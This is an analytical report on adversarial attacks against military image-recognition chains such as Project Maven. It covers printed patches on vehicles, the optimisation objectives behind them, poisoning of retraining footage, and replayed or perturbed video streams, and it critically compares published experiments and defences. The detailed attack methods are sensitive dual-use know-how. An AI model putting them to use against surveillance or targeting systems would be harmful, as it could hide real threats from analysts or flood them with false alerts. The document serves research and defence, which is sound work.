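# Adversarial Perturbations and Poisoned Footage in Multi-Sensor Military Surveillance

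## How a surveillance chain works and where it can be manipulated

Military surveillance now depends on software that picks objects out of video before anyone watches it. The surveillance chain starts when a drone, mast camera or satellite records a scene and sends the video to the ground by radio. There, a recognition model marks vehicles, ships or people in each frame. Other programs then track the marked objects, compare them with radar or infrared readings and alert an analyst. The chain also has a return path, because the people who maintain the recognition models need stored footage to train the next version.

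An opponent can interfere with the chain through the images it receives. Researchers showed in 2013 that small, calculated changes to an image, unnoticeable to a human viewer, can make a neural network (the kind of model behind most modern image recognition) give a wrong answer. The concern here is friendly classifiers, meaning recognition models that belong to the side operating the chain, whoever made or altered the footage they receive.

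Manipulated footage can harm a friendly classifier in two ways. In a direct attack, something in the picture makes the model err while analysing it, so the defender misses a detection. The footage can also affect later versions of the model if operators archive it and someone labels it for training. A model trained on manipulated footage may go on making mistakes on pictures that nobody has altered.

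### Project Maven

The best-known chain of this kind is the American Project Maven, which Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up in April 2017 because analysts could not keep up with the volume of surveillance data. Allen (2017), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described teams that worked around the clock but got through only a fraction of one drone's output. Nobody looked at most of the sensor data. SCSP's *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), from a US think tank, gives the same origin and names object detection as Maven's core function. The first algorithms reached analysts in December 2017, for drone missions against ISIS. Allen also warned in 2017 that invisible image changes can fool such systems and that attackers can poison their training data.

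The name Maven now refers to both a set of computer vision models and a command platform. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the Pentagon's mapping and imagery agency, took over the models in January 2023. The platform, the Maven Smart System from the software company Palantir, displays the models' detections alongside a headquarters' other information. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reports that the platform draws on more than 150 sources, including drone video, satellite images, radar and infrared sensors.

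In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make the Maven Smart System a program of record, which gives it stable long-term funding, by the end of the fiscal year in September. He also moved oversight from NGA to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and gave future contracting to the Army, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), which cites Reuters. Officials quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) said the number of users grew from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September. They also credited the system with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran, or roughly 340 a day. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands, including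 the reserves, in October.

The supervising office was renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026. Its programmes continue unchanged, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts have urged the Pentagon to publish more about the office. Officials say much more in public about Maven's inputs and outputs than about the steps between them, so outsiders have to rely on how such systems generally work to understand the link, the tracker and the fusion step.

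### One vehicle through the chain

When a drone films a truck on a country road, the camera's image sensor turns light from the truck into a grid of numbers. The truck fills very little of that grid, and it would fill even less in an image taken from orbit. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, told The Cipher Brief that an object his agency needs to identify fills about 0.02 per cent of the field of view. In a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, that would be a square of about 20 by 20 pixels.

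An attacker can target the sensor itself, using electromagnetic signals to corrupt its output without changing the scene. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026) reports a lack of effective defences. It also notes that the effect varies with the system's configuration and the attack's settings, so a result on one camera does not reliably predict the result on another.

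An encoder on the drone then compresses the video, which throws away fine detail, and a transmitter sends it down. Compression can wipe out a delicate perturbation, but it can also remove detail the detector needs. On the ground, software splits the video into still frames and passes them to the detector. For each frame, the detector produces boxes, each with a class ("truck") and a confidence score, and drops every box below a set threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the truck scores 0.49, later steps receive no record of the truck.

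The tracker joins boxes from successive frames into a path. It can usually bridge a short gap, so an attacker who wants the truck to vanish has to defeat the detector in most frames over many seconds. Tracking also adds a weakness, because a track that jumps to the wrong vehicle may stay there. Fusion then compares the track with reports from other sensors, providing the overlapping sources that Whitworth wanted behind each identification.

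The remaining detections appear on an analyst's screen. In the Maven Smart System, yellow outlines mark potential targets and blue ones mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. The analyst confirms or rejects the highlighted truck. The plan from the beginning was for software to take over the first pass through the video from three-person teams, leaving people more time to confirm what it had highlighted (*How Silicon Valley Is Helping the Pentagon Automate Finding Targets*, 2022).

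Some of the truck footage goes into storage, and labellers draw boxes and write class names for the next round of training. In 2017 people had to label more than 150,000 images by hand for Maven's first training sets. By 2024 NGA was preparing a labelling contract worth more than $700 million, according to Defense One (2024). NGA also aims to improve how it converts analysts' recorded observations into labels and to give the models more analyst feedback, according to its undated official page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. An analyst's decision about the truck can therefore become a training example.

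An attacker needs something different at each of these points.

| Step | What happens there | What an attacker needs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | The truck and its surroundings reflect light | Presence in the scene: a pattern, a cover or a decoy | Missed, mislabelled or false objects |
| Camera | The sensor turns light into pixels | A signal that reaches the sensor, such as a laser or radio waves | Corrupted parts of the picture |
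| Encoding and link | The drone compresses and transmits the video | Access to the signal: enough power to jam it, or a way past its protection | Noise, dropout, altered or replayed video |
| Detector | A model draws boxes and scores them | Influence over the picture at an earlier step, or access to the network | Missed, mislabelled or false objects |
| Tracker | Software joins boxes into a path | The same influence, kept up over many frames | Broken or swapped tracks |
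| Fusion | Software compares several sensors | Influence over more than one sensor, or over the one that counts most | A wrong reading wins |
| Alert and analyst | A person checks highlighted objects | Enough false detections to fill the queue, or access to the network | Late, hurried or absent review |
| Archive | Operators store footage | Footage that the defender will choose to keep, or access to the network | Manipulated pictures wait for later use |
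| Labelling | People or software name the objects | Influence over the labellers, their tools or their pictures | Wrong labels, or correct labels on manipulated pictures |
| Retraining | A new version learns from the examples | Influence over part of the training data, or over a supplier | Lasting errors and hidden behaviour |

The importance of the rows that call for network access is disputed. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 report for the research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues set them aside. They reason that anyone who can rewrite pixels inside the defender's network can also launch more destructive attacks there, so a realistic attacker of the recognition model has to change physical objects. This is a fair point about priorities, but they concede that an intruder could alter data subtly and keep access for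 a long time, since operators repair a system that has crashed but keep using one whose errors they have not noticed. The argument also does not cover the training route, where an attacker needs no break-in if the defender voluntarily collects the manipulated footage.

### Adversarial examples, poisoning and plain corruption

Write x for a picture as a list of numbers, y for the correct answer and f for the model. The loss L is a single number that grows as the model's output moves away from y. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's internal weights. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture:

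maximise L(f(x + d), y) over all changes d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε

Here d is the perturbation, ‖d‖ is its size under a chosen measure, and ε is the budget, the largest size the attacker allows. A common measure is the largest change to any single pixel, and with a small enough budget people see no difference. The altered picture x + d is called the adversarial example. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also includes the reverse formulation, in which the attacker looks for the smallest d that makes the model output a class the attacker has chosen. An attack is targeted if the attacker chooses the class and untargeted if any wrong class will do.

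Attackers with access to the model find d using the gradient of the loss, which shows how to change each pixel to raise the loss fastest. The fast gradient sign method takes one step in that direction. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps, recomputing the gradient each time and bringing the total change back within the budget after each step.

A printed pattern on a vehicle is subject to different limits. Its colours can be as conspicuous as the attacker likes, but it may cover only a limited area, and it has to work at distances and angles and in lighting that the attacker does not control. Attackers usually handle this variation by maximising the average loss over many simulated views instead of the loss on one picture. Detectors are also harder to fool than models that give one label to a whole image because, as NIST points out, the attack has to succeed in many candidate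 boxes of different sizes.

A detector's loss typically has separate parts for whether an object is present, where it is and what it is. A successful attack on the first part causes suppression, where the detector fails to report a truck, for example. A successful attack on the last part causes mislabelling, where the detector reports the truck as something else.

These are all evasion attacks, which manipulate the input to a trained model while it is in use. Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying examples, as NIST defines it. A backdoor attack involves both stages, since the attacker plants a trigger during training and later includes it in the model's input.

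Noise, dropout and replayed video fall outside both groups. An enemy who jams a video link is an adversary, but jamming degrades the picture without using a perturbation d computed against the model. In a replayed video, every frame is genuine and the detector may be right about all of them, but old footage is presented as current. Making the detector more robust would not prevent this, but checking that each frame is fresh and comes from the right camera would. NIST likewise excludes ordinary inaccuracy from its taxonomy and leaves attacks on the surrounding computer systems to conventional cybersecurity.

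Any object that covers part of a truck makes the truck harder to detect. In an experiment, a lower detection score after adding a calculated pattern to a vehicle therefore shows an adversarial effect only if a plain or random pattern of the same size lowers the score less.

### What the attacker has to know

The calculation above needs the model's gradient, but armies do not give outsiders access to their detectors. Researchers therefore classify attacks by how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, while a black-box attacker cannot see inside it but, under NIST's definition, can send it queries and read the replies. Such access is realistic for a commercial online service but less plausible for a military detector, because the attacker seldom sees its output. The remaining option is a transfer attack, in which the attacker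 trains a substitute model, computes the perturbation on it and hopes the perturbation also works on the real one.

Zhang and colleagues measured how an attacker's knowledge of a model affects the success of an attack. They trained a small network to 73 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, and attacked it with the fast gradient sign method. An attacker with the full model cut accuracy to 8 per cent. One who knew the architecture and the training data, but had to train a stand-in model, cut it to 10 per cent. Accuracy fell to 15 per cent when the attacker knew only the architecture, 16 per cent when the attacker knew only the data, and 18 per cent when the attacker knew neither. When the team blurred the stand-in's training pictures to imitate an attacker with different sensors, the figure rose only to 20 per cent.

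The paper concludes that the defender should protect model parameters and training data above all, but its results support this only weakly. Complete secrecy raised the model's accuracy under attack by ten percentage points, to 18 per cent, while guessing among ten classes would give 10. Secrecy does make the attack harder, since the attacker has to collect and label a substitute data set. The test conditions also favour the attacker, because the pictures are tiny, the attack may alter every pixel, and the alterations don't have to survive printing, distance or weather. In the same team's outdoor trial, printed patterns on a vehicle were much less effective. The paper cautions that results will differ from case to case and recommends that the Pentagon repeat the measurement on its production models.

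One study tested two ways of limiting what an attacker knows about the model, and both reduced accuracy. The first was to split the training data, build several models and keep some in reserve in case the one in use leaked. With three models, each trained on a third of the data, accuracy under the black-box attack was 10 to 12 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for the single model, because less data made weaker models. The second was to shuffle the pixels of every picture in a secret way before the model processed it. This blunted the attacks considerably, but the model lost a reported 20 per cent of its accuracy because image networks rely on neighbouring pixels staying next to each other.

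### Which errors reach a person

Suppression and false detection have very different effects in a working surveillance chain because analysts can review a false detection but may never see an object whose detection was suppressed. Scoring a detector can hide this difference by treating the two as opposite errors.

In the scenario Zhang and colleagues describe, people can examine only a small percentage of the incoming material. Software goes through the rest, and analysts review its positive detections. Published descriptions of Maven fit this pattern. MeriTalk (2025) quotes Whitworth on using AI to sift through millions of "detectors" a day, which must mean "detections". No staff could also watch all the material in which the software detected nothing.

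If the detector misses a truck, it draws no box, so the tracker has nothing to link and the analyst has nothing to confirm. Another sensor may still catch the truck, but otherwise the mistake is found only if someone happens to look. Zhang and colleagues estimate that, after an attack on a military's AI, a software update would take hours and developing a countermeasure would take days to weeks. They describe the time needed to notice the attack as "highly variable", depending on luck, how often people make spot checks, or statistical alarms.

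A false detection, by contrast, goes straight to a person, who can reject it, but checking it takes analysts' time. If each check takes thirty seconds, ten thousand false detections take about 83 hours, and real targets wait in the same queue. Zhang and colleagues add a further stage, in which the defender gives up and ignores the system. That outcome might be enough for an attacker with cheap decoys.

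Mislabelling can hide a real threat or raise a false alarm. If the model reports a missile launcher as a lorry and nobody has asked for alerts on lorries, the launcher may drop out of the review queue, which has the same effect as suppression. A lorry reported as a launcher will get attention at once.

Human approval of targets can catch an object that the software wrongly marked, but not one that it missed. Palantir says that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, and Newsmax reports that assurance alongside warnings from United Nations experts about targeting without human intervention. To find missed objects, the defender needs people to review a sample of footage with no detections, or a second sensor whose detections do not depend on the first.

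In a RAND study, Zhang and colleagues concluded that adversarial attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. They studied only hiding and left deception with decoys to later work, because they lacked time and resources and their sponsor preferred that scope. Their conclusion therefore does not extend to floods of false detections.

The two errors also affect retraining differently. When an analyst rejects a false detection, the correction can become a label that the next model learns from. When a truck's detection is suppressed, the analyst has no observation to correct. If the labels come mostly from what analysts have confirmed, the frames containing the truck are archived with it unmarked, and training on them without relabelling will treat the truck as part of the background. How often this happens in Maven is not public. Labelling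 frames from scratch, without the old model's boxes, would catch many such cases but take much longer.

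## Printed patterns on vehicles filmed from the air

In 2022 Zhang and colleagues reported an attempt to hide a Jeep Wrangler from a drone. They drove the Jeep around a remote property, through dense foliage and open high desert, while a professional drone photographer filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). In some of the footage the Jeep carried one or more adversarial patches, which are printed patterns calculated to make a detector fail. They also laid patches on the ground along the route.

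Researchers trained three detectors of the same design on different collections of overhead images and assumed an attacker with full knowledge of all three. Patches pasted digitally into those images cut detection to nearly zero, but patches were much less effective outdoors. In the sample frames from 100 feet (30 metres), the detectors drew two boxes on the patched Jeep instead of one, so an analyst would still have seen it marked. Above roughly that height, the patches stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

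The trial is hard to generalise from. Two of the detectors were trained on images of towns, none had a class for Jeeps, and one often labelled the bare Jeep a building. For the outdoor results, Zhang and colleagues give sample frames and an approximate height but no detection rates. They compared the patched Jeep only with the bare one and did not use a plain or random pattern as a control. They nevertheless estimate that at the distances at which military sensors operate, a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field, which would rule out moving vehicles.

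The same team's test of attacker knowledge used tiny pictures, so it is a poor guide to printed patches. The team suggests that the pictures may be so uniform that an attacker's stand-in model closely matches the defender's, which would make an attack without inside knowledge look stronger than it is.

### How a patch is calculated

The calculation starts with a random pattern and a set of photographs of the target vehicles. A program pastes the pattern onto each vehicle, runs the detector, and changes the pattern's colours in whatever direction lowers the detector's confidence. It repeats this many times. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, used an objective that looks like this in outline:

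minimise E[max S(x, P)] + a·N(P) + b·V(P) over all patterns P

Here x is a photograph with the pattern P pasted in, and S is the set of objectness scores, which measure the detector's confidence that each box contains any object. The program lowers the highest of these scores, averaged (E) over many simulated views that vary the pattern's size and rotation as well as brightness, contrast and noise. N grows when the pattern contains colours that a printer cannot reproduce, and V grows with abrupt colour changes between neighbouring points. The numbers a and b weight these two penalties.

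The penalty on abrupt changes makes a pattern easier to print and can also make it more effective. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) varied the penalty in a digital test. Without it, their pattern lowered objectness by 33 per cent on average. A moderate penalty increased the reduction to about 80 per cent, but a very strong one brought it down to 47 per cent because the pattern had become almost a single colour.

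A pattern that has to work in many views is much weaker than one made for a single picture. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured the difference on a segmentation model, which assigns a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes. The model lost 47 per cent of the vehicle pixels outside the patch when each of 24 pictures had its own pattern, and 6.5 per cent when all vehicles and views shared one pattern. Printing constraints lowered these figures to 26 and 3 per cent. No attacker knows the exact frame in advance, so only the shared pattern represents a realistic attack. A picture of a vehicle vanishing around a small patch is therefore weak evidence unless the same patch works in other pictures.

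### Why distance weakens a patch

A camera pixel records the average colour of everything that falls within it. Shrestha and colleagues built this limit into their calculation with a simple formula:

ρ = Rg / s

R is the number of coloured elements along one side of the pattern, s is the length of that side in metres, and g is the width of ground that one image pixel covers, also in metres. The result, ρ, is the number of pattern elements per image pixel in one direction. With R = 256, s = 2.0 m and g = 0.056 m per pixel:

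ρ = 256 × 0.056 / 2.0 ≈ 7.2

Each pixel then averages a block of about 7 by 7 elements. The patch is only about 36 pixels wide in the image, and stripes much narrower than 5.6 centimetres blur into one colour.

With a fixed lens, g grows in proportion to height. The camera that Shrestha and colleagues simulated has g = 0.056 m per pixel at a height of 40 metres. The same patch is about 71 pixels wide from 20 metres and 24 pixels wide from 60 metres. The vehicle shrinks at the same rate, but a detector can often recognise its outline after the pattern's fine detail is lost. At the object size Whitworth described, about 20 by 20 pixels, a six-metre truck gives g = 0.3 and ρ ≈ 38. A two-metre patch on that truck would be a blurred area of about 7 by 7 pixels.

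In simulation, the patches became much less effective with height. When the camera looked almost straight down, the segmentation model lost 69 per cent of patched vehicles at 19 to 30 metres, 18 per cent at 30 to 40 metres, 7 per cent at 40 to 50 metres and 4 per cent above that. An ordinary marking of the same size had almost no effect on this model at any height. Across all heights, the loss rate also fell as the view became more oblique, from 29 per cent within ten degrees of vertical to zero beyond sixty degrees. Each height band contains only 55 to 68 views of three simulated vehicles, so the exact percentages are uncertain. However, a 2020 study by den Hollander and colleagues, cited by Shrestha and colleagues, also found that patches against an aerial detector lose effect with distance. Du and colleagues point out that the 2020 study tested its patches only digitally.

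Height is not a term in the formula. A longer lens makes g smaller, so a camera high above a vehicle can resolve as much of a patch as a wide-angle camera close to it. RAND's limit of 100 feet therefore applies only to one combination of camera and patch. The football-field estimate assumes that the image gets coarser as the sensor moves away, which is true for a fixed lens but not for a surveillance camera that zooms in.

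Distance also matters far less if the attacker can add the pattern after the camera has taken the picture. *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, by van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf of the Dutch research organisation TNO, describes a test on footage of nine vehicles, including a T-72 tank and a BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, at distances of 1,000 to 4,500 metres. The researchers laid a faint digital pattern over the whole frame, changing no pixel by more than 8 of 255 brightness steps. They calculated one pattern using only vehicles at 1,500 metres and applied it at the other distances. It reduced the detector's mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 per cent for how well a detector finds and labels objects, by a median of more than 95 per cent. A pattern based on two of the vehicles was equally effective on the other seven.

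In that test, the pattern reached the detector at full sharpness no matter how far away the vehicle was. But the attacker needs complete knowledge of the detector and access to the camera or its video stream, which van Lier and colleagues describe as a worst case. Their result supports the idea that printed patches fail at a distance because they lose detail, since a pattern that keeps its detail still works on small, distant vehicles.

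### Printed patches at 40 and 60 metres

Du and colleagues reported much stronger physical effects than RAND, and from greater heights. They filmed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. Their target was YOLOv3, a widely used detector, which they had retrained to find cars from above. They calculated the patches using 780 photographs of the street and 500 of the car park, then printed them and placed them on the roofs of three cars or, in the street, as strips on the ground around a car.

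The team divided a car's average objectness score with the patch by its average score without it, so a ratio of 0.25 means that the patch cut the score to a quarter. In the street, filmed from 40 metres, roof patches gave ratios between 0.197 and 0.343. In the car park, filmed from 60 metres, the ratios were 0.208 for a blue car in the shade, 0.509 for a grey car in the sun and 0.746 for a white car in the sun. The grey and white cars were also in the sun in the street, where their ratios were 0.251 and 0.285, so their patches were much less effective from 60 metres. This fits the band limit, although the camera, the surroundings and the patch also changed.

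A patch can lower a car's score without hiding the car from the detector. If a car scores 0.95 without a patch, a ratio of 0.746 lowers the score to 0.71, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 still reports the car. A ratio of 0.25 lowers the score to 0.24, and the detector misses it.

The physical test also had no printed random patch for comparison. In Du and colleagues' digital test, random patterns lowered objectness by 29 per cent in the street and 51 per cent in the car park. Roof patches in the physical street test lowered it by 66 to 80 per cent, so the calculated pattern very probably contributed there. In the car park, the printed patches lowered the grey car's score by 49 per cent and the white car's by 25 per cent, no more than a random pattern had done digitally. A printed random pattern might have done less than a digital one, but without a test of one, only the blue car gives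 good evidence of an adversarial effect from 60 metres.

Woo and Lee repeated the digital part of this work and also measured mAP, which fell from 56.2 per cent to 6.0 per cent with a calculated roof patch and to 20.0 per cent with a random one. Their results for the different placements, on the side-street pictures without added weather, were as follows.

| Placement | mAP, calculated patch | mAP, random patch | Loss of objectness, calculated | Loss of objectness, random |
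|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 6.0% | 20.0% | 72.6% | 29.1% |
| Three strips around the car | 7.5% | 27.3% | 85.5% | 20.7% |
| Two strips beside the car | 10.9% | 39.7% | 67.4% | 15.7% |

Woo and Lee's mAP figures for the roof do not support their conclusion that the calculated patterns, rather than simple covering, cause most of the damage. The random patch accounts for 36 of the 50 percentage points lost, leaving 14 for the calculated pattern. The conclusion fits the objectness figures better, where the random patch has less than half the effect of the calculated patch.

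Woo and Lee also report that the best placement differed between the digital and physical tests. In the digital test, three strips around the car lowered objectness most. On the real street, roof patches did better. The two stationary cars in the sun had ratios of 0.251 and 0.285 with a roof patch, against 0.429 and 0.748 with strips. Woo and Lee suggest that a roof patch stays aligned with the car, while small placement errors and changes of view disturb the strips. The band limit may also contribute, since the strips were only 20 centimetres wide, or less than four pixels at g = 0.056. However, the evidence for this reversal comes from only two cars at one site, and the reversal disappears when measured by mAP, because the roof patch was already slightly ahead on that measure in the digital test.

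Woo and Lee's advice against simulating rain, snow and fog while calculating a patch also depends on the choice of measure. They give this advice because patches made with simulated weather lowered objectness less than patches made without it. But the patches made with simulated weather produced a lower mAP for every placement, both in clear pictures and in simulated weather.

Their physical results come from Du and colleagues' experiment. All eleven ratios in their physical table match the earlier ones to three decimal places, and the caption cites that work. The frame counts, 5,225 from the street and 2,126 from the car park, are the sums of Du and colleagues' patched and unpatched footage. The text describes the filming as part of the new study, so a reader could easily mistake the table for an independent replication.

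### A test against ordinary markings

Shrestha and colleagues put the missing comparison at the centre of their study. In a simulated city, they placed two-metre patches on a box truck and two pickups that had played no part in the calculation, and rendered 2,534 views from heights of 19 to 63 metres. An attack succeeded if a model found the vehicle in the unaltered picture and lost it in the patched one. The team then put an ordinary marking of the same size on the same vehicles and subtracted its success rate:

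net effect = success rate of the patch − success rate of the marking

On the four detectors, the patches succeeded in 2.9 to 6.8 per cent of cases and the ordinary marking in 1.1 to 4.9 per cent. The largest net effect was 2.6 percentage points. On RetinaNet, the detector the team had used to calculate the patches, it was no more than 1.9 points. Depending on the detector and patch, the marking alone accounted for between about a third and nine-tenths of the raw success rate.

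Segmentation models were more vulnerable. The largest net effect on one was 0.596, but that model found only 27 per cent of the vehicles even without a patch. The net effect on the segmentation model used in the calculation was 0.100 to 0.127.

Poor colour reproduction does not explain the weak results on detectors. The team printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours and found the reproduced colours 46 per cent less vivid than those requested. They calculated one patch from the measured colours and another from the usual idealised set. The measured-colour patch did better against some segmentation models and worse against some detectors, but neither patch had much effect on any detector.

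For the physical test, the team put printed patches on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed each with and without the patch. Moving the camera closer in proportion to the size of the model reproduces the geometry of a full-size vehicle seen from higher up. Of 24 pairs of photographs, 21 corresponded to heights within the simulated range. RetinaNet found the vehicle in all 21 unpatched photographs and in all 21 patched ones. The upper bound on the success rate, at 95 per cent confidence, is then:

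1 − 0.05^(1/21) ≈ 0.133

If the true rate were 13.3 per cent, all 21 pairs would still fail one time in twenty. The test did not detect any transfer from simulation to print, but it cannot rule out the 12.1 per cent rate that the simulation gave for near-vertical views. The upper bound of 13.3 per cent is also too low, because the 21 pairs come from only seven camera positions. Counting each position as one trial would raise the bound to about 35 per cent. Shrestha and colleagues warn against applying their bound to full-size vehicles outdoors.

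One patch worked, in a photograph taken from closer than the simulated range, where it lowered the vehicle's score from 0.570 to 0.356. Two usable photographs are too few to estimate a success rate, but the one success occurred at close range, where the band limit is least severe.

### Why the physical results disagree

The three physical tests differ in almost everything that could affect the outcome.

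| Study | Vehicles | Height | Comparison | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | One Jeep | Up to 120 m | Bare vehicle | Boxes on the vehicle | No effect above about 30 m |
| Du and colleagues | Three cars | 40 and 60 m | Bare vehicle | Average objectness | Scores 25 to 80 per cent lower |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Two die-cast models | Equivalent to 21 to 49 m | Bare vehicle in the photographs, ordinary marking in simulation | Vehicles lost | None of 21 lost |

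Height explains the decline within each study better than it explains the differences between studies. Du and colleagues found their strongest effects at 40 metres, which is above the height at which RAND's patches had stopped working and within the range that the die-cast models covered. Cameras with different lenses and resolutions capture different amounts of detail from the same height, so a fair comparison would use metres per pixel.

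The missing controls make the effect reported by Du and colleagues look larger than it is, especially in the car park. In the street, the lack of controls probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because the printed roof patches lowered scores more than twice as much as random roof patches did in the digital test. The evidence for the strips is weaker, because those around the white car lowered its score by 25 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for random strips in the digital test.

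The choice of measure accounts for part of the gap. Du and colleagues count a patch that lowers a score from 0.95 to 0.55 as a large effect, while Shrestha and colleagues count it as a failure. But the die-cast vehicles' scores hardly changed either, falling by 0.024 on average, and most of that drop came from a single camera position.

A more likely explanation is that the two teams started with attacks of very different strength. Du and colleagues calculated each patch for one detector at one site, using hundreds of photographs of that site. Shrestha and colleagues wanted one patch that would work on unfamiliar vehicles seen from almost directly overhead at many heights, and required it to resemble an ordinary cargo marking. Their patch barely affected detectors even in simulation, so printing could not have weakened it much further. Their physical test is therefore weak evidence of how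 printing affects a strong patch.

The literature also contains fewer independent tests than its citations suggest. Shrestha and colleagues cite two earlier studies as consistent with their own result. One is a 2022 paper by Hartnett and four colleagues, all of whom also wrote the RAND report. The other is by Woo and Lee, whose physical figures come from Du and colleagues. The same measurements are thus cited as evidence both that patches still work when printed and that they lose much of their effect.

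The tests support only the claim that a printed roof pattern can sharply lower a detector's confidence from about 40 metres when the attacker knows the detector and has photographed the site in advance. The evidence for larger distances or unfamiliar sites is weak, and an attacker who cannot meet these conditions might do as well by covering the vehicle with a tarpaulin.

### Training a detector to expect patches

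Because patches are sensitive to scale, Zhang and colleagues suggest that defenders resize each frame, run detectors trained for different object sizes and combine the results, since one pattern is unlikely to defeat every detector. The researchers also expect other sensors, such as radar, to reveal a vehicle that a printed pattern hides from the camera.

*ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) changes the detector's training instead, and needs only the boxes that labellers have already drawn. It begins with ordinary fine-tuning, the further training of an existing detector on labelled pictures from the site. The next phase blacks out everything outside the boxes and puts patches of random colours on the cars, so that the detector learns to recognise a car with something on its roof. A detector trained only on such pictures starts to report anything that is not black, so the last phase mixes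 the original pictures back in.

The team used 780 of Du and colleagues' street pictures for training and 63 for testing. The table gives the average confidence for cars in the pictures; the usual threshold is 0.5.

| Condition | Original detector | After ordinary fine-tuning | After ARMOR training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Digital patch calculated on the original detector | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
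| Digital patch calculated on the detector under test | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Printed patch calculated on the original detector | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.75 |

These figures also measure the effect of attacker knowledge more realistically than RAND's test on tiny pictures. Fine-tuning gives a detector some protection against an attacker who has only the public version, but none against one who obtains the fine-tuned version. Using a detector with a different design helps more. When Wang and colleagues tried the YOLOv3 patch on YOLOv11n, a much smaller fine-tuned detector, confidence fell only from 0.66 to 0.55.

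ARMOR's advantage is smaller in average precision, which depends on whether cars score higher than everything else in the pictures, whatever the threshold. With ordinary fine-tuning, average precision stayed at 0.99 under the patch made on the original detector and at 0.95 under the one made on the fine-tuned detector, compared with 1.00 and 0.97 for ARMOR. Most patched cars therefore still scored higher than the background after ordinary fine-tuning, although their average confidence was far below 0.5. A defender at that site could recover many of them by lowering the threshold. In a busier scene, the same change might give analysts too many false detections, and 63 pictures of one street are not enough to tell how often that would happen.

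The defence can also make the detector less confident when motion blurs the image. To test this, Wang and colleagues filmed palm-sized model cars with pull-back motors. Without a patch, the detector's confidence was 0.65 with ARMOR and 0.95 after ordinary fine-tuning. With a printed patch, ARMOR did better, at 0.59 compared with 0.23. The team suspects that ARMOR makes the detector rely so heavily on the appearance of the car itself that blur affects it more.

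An attacker who knows about the defence can do better than the results in the table. The team tried several ways of calculating the patch, and the most effective lowered ARMOR's average confidence to 0.48, just below the usual threshold, but they tested that version only digitally. In the printed tests, the attacker knew the original detector but not the defence, and the team again compared patched cars with bare cars rather than with cars carrying a random printed patch.

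## Video altered between the camera and the classifier

The digital pattern that van Lier and colleagues laid over distant vehicles works only if the attacker can alter the video stream, which is much harder than watching it.

### Reading a feed and writing to one

In the best-known breach of military drone video, the intruders only viewed the footage. In December 2009, Gorman, Dreazen and Cole reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Insurgents Hack U.S. Drones* that militants in Iraq had captured live video from American Predator drones with a $26 program. Some of the drones' links were unencrypted, so anyone with a suitable dish and receiver could pick up the video. US forces found recordings on a captured militant's laptop in late 2008 and on other laptops in July 2009. Officials said they had no evidence that militants had taken control of a drone or interfered with its flight.

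The program could only receive, so to insert false pictures the militants would have needed a transmitter that could overpower or replace the drone's signal at the ground station and send video in a format the station accepted. The episode shows that outsiders could watch the video, but not that anyone altered it or had the means to.

Even an attacker who can only view the feed can use it to prepare for altering it later. Captured video shows the real feed's resolution, viewing angle and compression, and it can provide images for training a stand-in model.

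### Replayed and frozen video

The simplest way to corrupt a feed is to replay old footage or freeze a single frame. The attacker needs no knowledge of the classifier, and the substitution can deceive a person as well as a model.

The attacker's main difficulty is timing. *Stealthy Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (Li, Neupane and colleagues, 2019) points out that an attacker rarely knows when the event to be hidden will happen. The false video therefore has to run for long periods, and its weather, people and movements may stop matching the real scene. If several cameras cover the site, the attacker also needs consistent false footage for each one.

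Li and colleagues were considering care homes and shops. Video from a moving drone would be harder to imitate, because the view changes constantly and the operator knows where the drone is flying. Video from a fixed mast camera pointed at an empty road at night would be much easier to imitate.

### A perturbation for a live stream

Li and colleagues at the University of California, Riverside, and the US Army Research Laboratory wanted to hide one kind of activity while leaving the rest of the video intact. They assumed the attacker knew the classifier and its training data and could alter the stream by intercepting it or using preinstalled malware.

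The team attacked C3D, a leading video classifier at the time. It recognises actions from clips of 16 consecutive frames, which software cuts from the stream with a sliding window. An attacker cannot calculate a new perturbation for every clip as it arrives, so they prepared a universal perturbation in advance, a single pattern that works on footage the attacker has not seen. The pattern changed no pixel by more than 10 of 255 brightness steps.

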